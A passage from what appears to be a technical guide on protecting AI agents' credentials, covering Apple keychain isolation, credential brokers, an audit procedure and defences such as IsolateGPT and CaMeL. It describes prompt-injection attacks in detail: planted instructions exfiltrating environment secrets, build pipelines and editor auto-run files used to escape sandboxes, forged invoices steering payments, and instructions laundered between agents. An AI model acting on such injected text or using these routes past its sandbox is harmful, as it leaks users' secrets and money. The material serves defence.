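Anthropic decided that narrow permissions were not enough for its own hosted agents. It argues that giving a model a limited token assumes the model can do little with it, and that this assumption becomes less safe as models improve. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox. Narrow permissions still matter there, because a misled model can make requests through the broker, and the token's permissions limit what those requests can do.

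### Temporary credentials in Amazon's AgentCore

Two flaws in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, show why an expiry time is not enough. AgentCore's software kit for Python includes a helper that installs packages in a sandbox. The helper put package names into a shell command without checking them properly, so a specially written name could run other commands.

AWS disclosed the first flaw as *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) in June and fixed it in version 1.6.1, but the fix was incomplete. It disclosed a second way past the check as *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) in July and fixed that in version 1.18.1.

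*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on the security company BeyondTrust's test of what an attacker could get. The check between the package name and the shell failed, but the isolation around the sandbox held. Customers could attach a role to the sandbox, which gave code inside it temporary credentials for other Amazon services. BeyondTrust was able to read these credentials because they were available inside the sandbox, where the isolation did not protect them.

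The exposure required a vulnerable version, a package name an attacker could influence and a sandbox with a role attached. The damage would depend on the role's permissions. The credentials were temporary, but code still running in the sandbox could presumably read their replacements too. BeyondTrust warned that the attacker's actions could look in Amazon's logs like the application's normal activity.

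AWS advises users who cannot upgrade not to pass the helper any package names that come from a model or another untrusted source. BeyondTrust recommends attaching a role only when the code needs one, and keeping that role's permissions narrow. BeyondTrust's advice would also help against other bugs, because a sandbox without credentials cannot leak any. The programmer's test runner follows the same rule.

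### Where the assistant's credentials should go

The programmer's three credentials need different arrangements. The repository token is the easiest to handle because the repository tool sends it unchanged in a web request. A broker can hold the token and release it only to the code host. The token should work only for this client's repository, so a misled model cannot use it to change her other projects.

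The mailbox password may not work with such a broker, because Docker's broker handles web traffic and many mail programs use other protocols. If the mail provider offers a web API that accepts tokens, the programmer can replace the password with a token limited to reading and sending mail, and store that token in the broker. Otherwise, the password can stay in the mail tool's process, and the PDF reader can run in a separate one.

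The payment key needs different handling if the payment service expects signed requests. According to Anthropic, a program that computes a signature from a placeholder gets an invalid one, because the broker inserts the real key only afterward. The payment tool would need a separate signer that receives the payment details and returns a signature. Docker does something similar with the keys programmers use to connect to code hosts. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures from the user's computer but cannot copy the key. On a Mac, the signer could use a key that never leaves the Secure Enclave.

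Copies of the old credentials may remain in backups of the settings file, in the shell's history or in the records of earlier sessions. After moving to the new arrangement, the programmer should revoke all three credentials and issue new ones, since the old copies would otherwise keep working.

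## Finding what the model can still reach through its host process

Giving each credential to one tool helps only if the tools run as separate programs. In many apps, they are functions and libraries inside one program, and iOS does not distinguish between them. According to Apple's technical note TN3137, the entitlements of the host process's main executable determine which items library code can access in the data protection keychain, so it makes no difference who wrote the library or what it is for.

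The rule holds because securityd checks the process that made the request. A login screen, an advertising library and a tool written for a language model all send their requests from the same process, so securityd treats them alike. The isolation that stops the weather app from reading the banking app's password therefore doesn't protect parts of the banking app from each other.

### What a library can read inside an app

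In Apple's example of sharing, App One belongs to its own group, to `SharedItems` and to the app group `AppSuite`. Suppose its developer adds a library that draws maps, and an attacker puts malicious code into an update to the library. The code can search without naming a group, so the attacker does not need to know what the groups are called. It requests every match and gets App One's bank passwords, the login token that App One shares with App Two, and anything the other apps in the suite have saved under the app group. It cannot read App Two's private items unless App Two uses the same library.

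The library can also change what it finds. Clerk, a company that makes login software, lets a developer's apps share a session through a keychain group. Clerk's *Shared session sync* warns that every app in the group "can read and replace the shared session". A malicious library in even the least important of those apps could replace the user's session with the attacker's, and whatever the user saved next might go into the attacker's account.

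Apple's *Third-party SDK requirements* makes developers responsible for all the code that third-party SDKs add to their apps. Since 2023, Apple has had a standard format for SDK makers to describe their privacy practices. These descriptions help developers choose between SDKs, but the chosen SDK still runs in the app's process.

Like the map library, a tool that a developer writes for a model runs in a process that can read all of App One's items, even if the tool only looks up recipes. The model can usually do much less through the tool than the process can. It has no entitlements or keychain access of its own, and it returns text, which the app turns into arguments for a function. If the function accepts only the name of a dish, an injected instruction can at most request the wrong recipe, but if it accepts the name of a keychain item or a script to run, the instruction could expose everything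 the process can read.

Narrow arguments are therefore a good defense against a misled model, but not against malicious code in the tool or in a library in the same process, because that code can call the keychain directly.

### Where the model and its tools run

The credentials a model can use depend mostly on where its tools run. Whether the model itself runs on the phone or in the cloud has little effect on this, though it matters a great deal for privacy.

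| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the tools run | Keychain access of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model with a local app | The provider's servers | The app's process | The app's groups |
| Apple's system model with the Foundation Models framework | Outside the app's process | The app's process | The app's groups |
| Custom model loaded into the app | The app's process | The app's process | The app's groups |
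| Command-line agent | Usually the provider's servers | The agent's process and programs it starts | Usually no groups, but possibly the older file-based keychain |

#### A remote model with a local app

A model on a provider's servers cannot open the phone's files or search its keychain. It can read only the secrets that the app puts in its context, perhaps by accident. It can also use the app's tools to do anything they allow.

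The app also needs code to communicate with the provider, and someone other than the app's developer often writes that code. In June 2026, Apple opened its Foundation Models framework, a programming interface for using language models in apps, to Claude, Gemini and models from any other provider that supports it. *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (Webb, 2026) recommends that providers publish their code as packages that developers add to their apps. Under the library rule, such a package has the app's keychain access. The framework also gives the package the full conversation transcript on every call, including tool results.

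Webb advises providers against having developers supply a key as plain text, because many would take the easiest route. A package can offer a sign-in process instead and save the resulting tokens in the keychain. If it saves them without naming an access group, other apps from the same developer may be able to read the tokens.

Some providers run tools such as web search and code execution on their own servers. Webb describes three ways for a package to report this work. The simplest passes on only the answer, so the tool does not appear in the transcript. These tools cannot reach the phone's keychain, but a search query could carry private text from the context to another company, and a developer who examined only the app would miss this.

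#### Apple's system model

Ziqiao Chen, an engineer in Apple's developer relations team, explains in *Using FoundationModels framework in Extensions* (2026) that the system does not load Apple's on-device model into the memory of the app that uses it. Chen adds that some kinds of app extension cannot use models through the FoundationModels framework because, for privacy reasons, they cannot use XPC, Apple's system for messages between processes.

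The tools remain in the app. According to Apple's *Tool* reference page, tool calling lets the model call the developer's own code. Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* gives the example of a tool that searches an app's database of bread recipes. When the user asks for three sourdough recipes, the model returns a tool call with a search term and a number from one to six, and the framework runs the tool's function in the app.

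The function is ordinary app code, so it has the keychain access of the process that created the session and the permissions that the user has given the app. For instance, a tool can read the user's contacts if the app can.

Every tool in a session stays available for later requests unless the developer restricts it. If the model summarizes incoming messages in a session that includes a payment tool, an instruction hidden in a message could lead to a payment. The developer can turn off tool calls for the summary request, but the message stays in the transcript and could still mislead the model when tools are available again. Summarizing messages in a separate session without the payment tool would be safer.

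An app's use of the framework does not show where its model runs. Apple's *Foundation Models* describes one interface for the on-device model, Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, other companies' servers and custom models. Webb demonstrates that a developer can switch between these just by creating the session with a different model. That edit can send the context to a new company or add a large library to the app without changing the tools' code.

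#### A custom model loaded into the app

Chen explains that an on-device model supplied by a developer does load into the memory of the app or extension. A developer's measurements in *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB* are consistent with this. Google's Gemma 4 model took up about 4.4 GB of an app's memory, and the phone limited the app to about 6 GB, even on an iPhone with 12 GB.

A model loaded into the app's memory still only produces text, so being there does not give it keychain access. The software that runs the model is the larger risk. It is library code that may have to decode images, audio and video from strangers, and a bug in it could give an attacker the same access as the bug in the assistant's PDF library.

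This arrangement keeps the user's text off other companies' servers, but it puts more code that handles untrusted data next to the app's secrets. The developer could load the model in an app extension that belongs to none of the app's keychain groups. Chen advises developers to test whether a model fits within an extension's memory limit.

#### A command-line agent

Wang and Sengupta (2026) translated Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, from Rust into Python, and they describe its structure in *From Translation to Superset*. The program sends the context to a remote model, or to a local one through a service such as Ollama. It then carries out the tool calls the model returns, for up to 50 turns by default. Each call goes through a policy check and an approval step before it runs in a sandbox. The default sandbox mode is read-only, another allows changes to the project folder,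 and a third removes the restrictions.

The sandbox applies to the tools, but the agent's own process starts with the permissions of the user who launches it from the terminal. As Quinn explains in *CodeSign with entitlements problem*, Terminal does not run in a sandbox, so a program started from it has none to inherit. The program does inherit the shell's environment variables, including any keys the user has put there.

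A bare command-line program usually belongs to no keychain access groups, so it cannot read another app's items in the data protection keychain. It can reach the older file-based keychain more easily. The `security` command, included with every Mac, works mainly with that keychain, and a search through Apple's current programming interface covers both the user's login keychain and the shared System keychain by default. Access lists still apply to each item, but if the user once clicked Always Allow for `security` on an item, a shell command proposed by the model could read that item without a prompt, provided the sandbox let the command run.

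The read-only mode would prevent such a command from changing a settings file, but it would not by itself protect the credentials in the file, since an attacker only needs to read them.

### When a helper has its own permissions

Code that runs outside the app's process has separate memory. Whether it also has separate permissions depends on how it starts and what its signature contains.

An app extension, such as a custom keyboard, is a small program inside an app's package that the system runs as its own process. Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS* explains that extensions have their own sandboxes and containers. Each also has its own app ID, and therefore its own private keychain group.

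In *KeyChain Sharing with App Extensions*, Quinn builds an app and an extension that share keychain items. The extension's ID is the app's ID followed by `.NotEnergy`. The two can share items only because both list the group `Test809012.shared` in their entitlements.

The provisioning profiles in this example are much broader than the entitlements. Each profile allows any group whose name begins with the team's ID, so the developer could add the extension to every one of the team's groups without new approval from Apple. A developer who looks only at the profile will therefore overestimate what the extension can read today. The profile also won't keep the extension out of a sensitive group if somebody adds that group to the extension's entitlements.

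Extensions share the containing app's privacy permissions, so if the user lets an app read their contacts, its extensions can read them too. An extension that opens attachments from strangers may therefore be able to read the user's contacts even if it has no access to their passwords.

On the Mac, a developer can also use an XPC service, a helper that the system starts for the app. If the service's signature includes the sandbox entitlement, the system gives it a new sandbox. Its keychain groups come from its own entitlements. In *can an xpc service access the keychain*, a developer had put an app and its service in the same keychain group, but the service kept getting an error. Sharing worked once the app saved the item in the data protection keychain instead of the file-based one.

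A command-line tool that the app starts itself is less isolated. Quinn explains that the tool has an entitlement to inherit the app's sandbox, so it has the same access to files and the network as the app. Apple's *Embedding a command-line tool in a sandboxed app* tells developers to give the tool its own signing identifier but only two entitlements, one for the sandbox and one for inheriting it from the app. Adding others can make the tool crash.

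It is less clear whether such a tool can read the app's keychain items. Quinn, in *Sandboxed Helper Tool Crashing in `libsystem_secinit`*, says the tool inherits all the app's static entitlements, but his example is permission to attach a debugger, not keychain access. According to TN3137, a program's keychain groups come from its own signature, and this tool's signature lists none. A developer should test whether the tool can read one of the app's items before relying on either answer.

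Apple offers a stricter kind of extension on iPhones, iPads and Macs for code that handles untrusted data. According to Apple's *Creating enhanced security helper extensions*, the extension's sandbox blocks most system services. The extension cannot display anything on the screen, and it must message the app when it needs a service. Apple's *Designing your browser architecture* recommends a similar division for web browsers, in which separate extensions handle different parts of the browser and each has its own sandbox.

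Apple's *Designing Secure Helpers and Daemons* warns that a divided app is not much more secure than an undivided one unless each part treats the others as potentially hostile. If an app grants every request from its restricted extension, an attacker who controls the extension has most of the app's permissions.

### Permissions that come from the environment

Entitlements determine only part of what a process can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, May 2026) examines agents that run on cloud servers, where credentials often arrive in environment variables or files. It describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment where they run and the privileges available there. The danger comes from ambient authority that the task does not need.

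In one of Goel's examples, an instruction in a project's introductory file leads a coding agent to send out the credentials in its environment, as a malicious test could in the programmer's original assistant. In another, the agent runs in a restricted container but can start the project's build pipeline, an automatic process that tests and publishes the code. The pipeline has production credentials, so the agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it with permissions the container lacks. A third agent has a company-wide account, so an employee can use the agent to get code that they could not open themselves.

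Goel also ran a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools, including a shell and a build pipeline. The experiment had four scenarios, each run ten times without a precaution and ten times with one.

| Unsafe behavior | Precaution | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell when file tools would be enough | Allow only listed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
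| Following instructions planted in a repository | Filter the text | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reading secrets from environment variables | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that sends out secrets | Check scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The result for removing secrets from the environment is the most dependable, and should also hold for newer models, because a command cannot read a secret that is no longer there. Filtering depends on recognizing harmful text, which can look like a legitimate part of the project, and it still failed half the time. It also added 3,219 seconds to the running time, compared with 23 seconds for removing the secrets.

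All ten runs with the policy check were safe, but its true failure rate could still be about one in four, and an attacker could write scripts designed to pass it. The precautions had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. The only drop was in the first scenario, where it completed six tasks instead of seven.

The tasks were artificial, so the percentages do not show how often agents leak secrets in practice. Real agents may also need some of the credentials that Goel could simply remove, in which case the developer can move them to a broker or a separate tool.

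### How to audit an agent's reach

An audit should list the read reach and use reach of each part of the agent. Read reach depends on the part's own process: its memory, its keychain groups and the files it can open. Use reach is harder to trace because it can pass through several parts. If the mail tool can write a file that the code editor runs, and the editor can use the repository token, the mail tool can use that token too. The auditor has to follow these links until no new secrets appear.

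The following procedure covers the main routes on a Mac. Most of it also applies to other systems, although the commands differ.

1. List every process, and for each one the tools and libraries that run inside it. Everything in one process gets the same entry.
2. Read the entitlements of the finished app and of each helper inside it. The command `codesign -d --entitlements - AppName.app` prints them. Note the app ID, the keychain access groups and the app groups. The embedded provisioning profile shows which other groups a later version could claim.
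3. Check whether each process has a sandbox. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* explains that the Activity Monitor app can show this in a column of its process list. Besides limiting access to files, the sandbox prevents an app from changing another app's preferences or sending automation commands to whichever app it likes.
4. List the environment variables that each process receives, and do so from inside the process. Print only the names, since the values may end up in a log or in the model's context. Repeat this for each way of starting the agent, because a program started from a terminal can receive variables that one opened from the desktop does not.
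5. From inside each process, try to open the files where secrets tend to collect, such as settings files, the shell's history, Git's configuration, browser data and backups. Include files that only the user's account can open.
6. List the local services that each process can contact, including programs that listen on network ports, XPC services and local model servers. For each service, find out what it will do and whether it checks which program is calling.
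7. Find the places where the agent keeps information between tasks. Codex CLI, for example, stores its conversation history and memories in a database, and Wang and Sengupta's version saves very long tool results as separate files. Apps in the same app group can also share files and preferences. Check these stores for secrets, and for text that one task could leave for another to read.
8. Look for programs outside the sandbox that act on files written inside it. These include code editors, backup programs and build pipelines. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that agents could cross their security boundaries by writing files that trusted programs outside later ran.
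9. For each tool the model can call, assume that an attacker chooses the arguments. Record every credential the tool could then use and everything it could return to the context.

The last step needs particular care with general-purpose tools. A calendar lookup has a few possible arguments, so the auditor can consider them all. A shell can run any program its sandbox allows, so its use reach includes nearly everything found in the earlier steps.

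Records of past sessions are useful but incomplete. The transcript in Apple's framework includes each tool's name, arguments and output. But when a tool reports an error, the framework normally restores an earlier version of the transcript, which could remove the failed call. A developer can change this behavior, or have each tool write its own log before it acts.

The audit covers only one version of the agent, so the developer should repeat it after adding a library, changing an entitlement or switching to a different model.

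### Auditing the assistant on a Mac

Suppose the freelance programmer builds her divided assistant as a sandboxed Mac app. The main app is the orchestrator and calls a remote model through the provider's package. The mail, repository and payment tools are XPC services that keep their credentials in the data protection keychain. The PDF reader is an ordinary app extension, and the repository tool starts the test runner as a command-line program. She has not yet set up a credential broker.

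Each part now has its own process, apart from the code that calls the model. The audit still finds several problems.

| What she checks | What she finds | What an attacker could do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | The provider's package runs inside the orchestrator | Use a malicious update to call any tool | Move the package to its own XPC service |
| Keychain groups | The payment key is in a group that all three tools share | Copy the key through a bug in the mail tool | Keep the payment tool out of shared groups and replace the key |
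| Environment | The test runner gets an old repository token when she starts the app from a terminal | Copy the token with a malicious test | Revoke the token and pass the test runner a fixed list of variables |
| Sandbox | The test runner inherits the repository tool's sandbox | Send out the client's code through the tool's network access | Run the tests in a virtual machine without a network connection |
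| Privacy permissions | The PDF reader can read her contacts because the app can | Read her contacts with a malicious PDF | Use an enhanced security extension and test whether it still has access |
| Local services | The payment tool still listens on a port she opened for testing | Request a payment from another program | Close the port |
| Stored information | The code and invoice contexts share one history database | Leave text in the code that later influences a payment | Use separate databases |
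| Outside programs | Her editor automatically runs commands from a file in the project folder | Run code with her account's permissions | Turn off the automatic commands |

The editor is the most serious problem, though it is not part of the assistant. A hidden instruction in the client's code could lead the model to propose a small change to the file that contains the editor's commands. The repository tool is allowed to make this change, and does. The next time the programmer opens the project, the editor runs the attacker's command outside the assistant's sandbox.

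That command could read files in her home folder and try to get passwords through `security`. Although it runs under the same user's account as the payment tool, Apple's isolation would stop it from reading the payment key in the data protection keychain, because the editor does not belong to the payment tool's group. But if the payment tool's test port were still open, the attacker would not need the key, since a command from the editor could connect to the port and request a payment.

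The client's build pipeline offers a similar route to systems beyond the programmer's computer. If it runs automatically whenever she uploads a change, a malicious script in that change could use the client's credentials. Separating the assistant's processes does not prevent this. She could ask the client to require a person's approval before the pipeline runs new code with production credentials. She could also use a repository token that cannot change the pipeline's settings.

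Moving the provider's package out of the orchestrator and into its own service takes more work than most of the other changes, but it removes a large library from the process that controls all the tools. The new service needs only the provider's access token and a connection to the provider. It still receives everything in the context, and an attacker who controlled it could return false tool calls. The orchestrator would check those calls just as it checks the model's.

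After she makes these changes, the model cannot read any of the three credentials, but it can still make the assistant use all three.

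## Controlling what isolated parts can ask of one another

In the divided assistant, the payment tool makes any payment the orchestrator requests, and the orchestrator gets its proposals from a model that reads mail from strangers. The programmer therefore has to control the requests between the parts, as well as the secrets each part holds.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone else induces it to use on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating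 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was acting for both Tymshare, which let it write statistics, and the user, who let it write debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which permission it was using for a particular file. Hardy explains that the compiler could not solve this by refusing every file in its directory, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of sensitive files would also fail, because it would need an update whenever Tymshare added another. The company then let programs choose between two permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two.

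Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no such capability to give the compiler.

In the assistant, the payment tool is the deputy. It has the programmer's permission to spend her money, which the attacker lacks. When the false invoice leads the model to propose a payment, the tool uses that permission for the attacker's purpose. The attacker's read reach is empty because no secret leaks, but their use reach includes the payment key.

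In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record reports the agency's warning that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That is true of the model itself, but the payment tool is ordinary software and can require a reference that an attacker cannot supply.

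### IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct test of phone-style isolation for apps that a language model operates. Each app consists of a description in ordinary language and, usually, a connection to an online service. Agents normally put all the descriptions in one context, but IsolateGPT gives each app a "spoke", a separate process with its own model instance and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests and carries every message between spokes. The operators that send these messages contain no language model, so an injected instruction cannot make them break the rules.

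Suppose a user asks the system to email a report that is stored on a cloud drive:

1. The hub's planning model chooses the email app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for that function, without naming an app.
3. The hub replies with the required formats for the request and the response. It identifies the drive app only by a temporary code.
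4. The email spoke sends a request in that format, and the hub asks for the user's consent before passing it on.
5. The drive spoke's operator checks the format, and its model gets the file. The response returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.

The hub gives every spoke the same list of functions, whether or not the user has installed apps that provide them. A malicious app therefore cannot use the list to find out which other apps the user has, much as an iOS app cannot find out whether another developer's app has saved a password.

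Users can grant permission once, for a session, or permanently, but they cannot grant permanent permission for irreversible actions such as purchases. The permission dialog includes a warning if a request does not fit the hub's plan for the task.

To test the effect of isolation, Wu and colleagues built a second system, VanillaGPT, with the same features but a shared context. In one test, the user wanted the cheaper of two taxi rides. The description of an app called Quick Ride included an instruction to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. The model followed the instruction in VanillaGPT, but in IsolateGPT the instruction never left Quick Ride's spoke, and the fares stayed correct.

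The team also ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control one another or steal data. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. IsolateGPT stops these attacks only if users refuse permission, which the team assumed they would. Even if users approved every request, at most 7.6% of the attacks would succeed, less than half the rate without isolation. But the team counted warnings only during attacks, so it did not measure how often harmless requests trigger them too.

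Isolation did not make the answers less accurate. It added less than 30% to the running time of 75.73% of the queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no apps. When apps had to work together, the average time doubled from 24.7 to 49.3 seconds. That excludes the time a person would spend reading the dialogs, because the test software approved them automatically. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Faster and cheaper models should reduce the delay and cost, but the extra planning steps will remain.

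Wu and colleagues assume that neither the model nor its host computer is compromised, although they accept that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker who controls the host can defeat the isolation, because the host's operating system keeps the processes apart. A compromised model would do less damage, because the operators would still check message formats and ask for consent, but the warnings would be unreliable because they depend on the hub's model.

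IsolateGPT also leaves attacks within a single app out of scope, and aims only to stop them from spreading. If the programmer asked IsolateGPT to pay her invoices, including the false one, contact between the mail app and the payment app would be expected, so the hub would probably show no warning and she would have to notice the wrong account number herself.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) chooses the agent's actions before any model reads untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data came from. It does not rely on the user to recognize an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes CaMeL as a version of Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that can request actions never sees untrusted text and the model that reads the text has no tools.

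Suppose the programmer asks her assistant to pay this week's invoice from Harlow Print, a supplier. With CaMeL, the request would go as follows:

1. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short Python program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes a payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the message in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
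3. A quarantined model reads the message and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it cannot act on any instructions in the message.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from an email. Anything the program computes from them keeps that record.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks each value and its origin against a security policy. If the policy requires the account number to come from the programmer's own records, the interpreter refuses the payment.

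The first three steps keep an email from adding actions to the program. They would not stop the false invoice, because the program already includes a payment. The last step stops that attack only if somebody has written a suitable policy.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how systems of this kind label values computed from data of different origins. Every value has a label. If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z is the join of the labels of x and y, written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), which is the least permissive combination. A value computed from trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted.

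The same rule protects secrets. For example, if only the programmer and her client can read some code, and only the programmer and a supplier can read an email, then only the programmer can read a summary of both, so the mail tool would not send it to the supplier. A tool call goes ahead only if the labels of each argument and of the context in which it was proposed meet that tool's policy.

An attacker can still influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. For instance, a fake button on a web page could lead the agent to take a harmful path that the planning model had included for another situation.

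The tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a condition's influence on a value. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the interpreter may still treat the "no" as trusted, even though the email determined it.

### What CaMeL costs

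Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and the attacks are instructions hidden in the data that the tools return. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in an AgentDojo run. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, which lets the model read each result before choosing the next action, completed 59. With attacks present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and the paper's system completed 356.

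These figures may make CaMeL look worse than it is, since they come from a competing project that had to adapt the software. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks from defenses of this type at up to 30%, while Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's original loss as comparatively modest. Part of the difference may come from how well developers describe the tools. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, but AgentDojo's standard descriptions do not explain what the output looks like, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to get reasonable results.

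Better descriptions do not help when the right action depends on the contents of the data. If the programmer tells her assistant to do whatever her client asked for in their latest email, the planning model cannot write the program without knowing what is in the email.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. They asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applications. In the database, they hid an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

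The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any such system with two or more agents and a source of untrusted data has this weakness.

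Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on the output of any tool, so any data derived from tool output must be passed in the variables. The receiving agent can use the variables when its program runs, but its planning model cannot read them. For example, the instruction could be to pay an invoice with the supplied amount, which would be a variable.

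The tests used a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
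| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks were fixed and nobody had adapted them to the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models followed some injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Multi-CaMeL's zeros are also limited because it was tested without policies on the data in tool calls. The results mainly concern actions that an attacker adds to a plan. They provide little evidence about false data in an action the user requested, such as the wrong account number in a payment.

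Stronger models lost less usefulness. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

*ATrust* (November 2026) relaxes the strict separation to keep more of the agent's abilities. It starts with a narrow set of trusted information and adds to it as the task requires. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, between 0.18% and 4.48% of attacks succeeded, and in eight of the ten the agent completed more tasks than with no defense. This tradeoff may suit a research assistant, but it is a poor one for a payment tool, because an attacker can send a thousand emails and needs only one to work.

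### Free text, typed messages and selected objects

These systems all restrict what one part can send another, and the form of the message largely determines how well the restriction works. Free text is the most flexible form and the least safe, because the receiving model may treat any part of it as an instruction.

A typed message has fixed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the model that reads untrusted text pass only four kinds of value to the model that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold an instruction. The paper also limits the length of lists, since an attacker could otherwise spell out a message as a list of numbers.

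This approach was tried with three agents. In the shopping agent, one model read each product review and returned two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The calendar agent converted emails into choices from a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent replaced each bug report with the type of bug and the file and line numbers that seemed to be involved.

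| Agent | Tasks completed with free text | Tasks completed with typed messages | Attacks that succeeded with free text | Attacks that succeeded with typed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Typed messages did not make the first two agents less useful, because a few numbers or time slots contained everything the acting model needed. Bug reports explain what went wrong and what should have happened, and much of that does not fit into a list of line numbers. The programmer should therefore lose little by using the four fields she already has for invoices, but similar limits on her coding work would make the assistant less useful.

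A typed message can still contain false information, as the false invoice does. For example, a dishonest review could lead to a product getting a score of 10 it doesn't deserve. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection and do not try to prevent it.

The third form of message refers to an object that the user has selected. When a user opens a document through a file picker, the app can get access to that document but not to the rest of the folder. This is close to Hardy's capability. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin with the same title as Hardy's article, shows how to repair the compiler in this way. A separate launcher with few permissions opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name, so the compiler has no name to misuse.

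For payments, the equivalent of a file picker is a list of saved payees. The programmer selects Harlow Print, and the payment tool receives a reference to that record, which already contains the right account number.

| Form of message | Payment example | What an attacker's email could change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A paragraph asking for payment of an invoice | Anything, including which action the receiver takes | The receiver has to interpret it |
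| Typed fields | An account number and an amount | The values, within their permitted types | The developer has to design fields for each task |
| Selected object | A saved payee that the programmer chose | Nothing about who receives the money | The user has to make the selection and maintain the list |

The selection has to come from the programmer. If the model chose the payee from the list, an email could still lead it to pay the wrong supplier, though not someone outside the list.

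### One permitted payment and one refused payment

The programmer can combine these methods. Her payment tool keeps its own list of payees, with an account number and a spending limit for each. It checks the orchestrator's code signature and accepts requests from no other sender, because the attacks on iOS links exploited apps that did not check who sent a message. The orchestrator labels every value with its origin, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

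Suppose she tells the assistant to pay Harlow Print's latest invoice, and her limit for that supplier is $600. The first request below comes from a genuine invoice. The second comes from the attacker's email, which gives new bank details that the model has tried to use.

| Field | Permitted request | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |
| Action | Pay an invoice (from the programmer's request) | Pay an invoice (from the programmer's request) |
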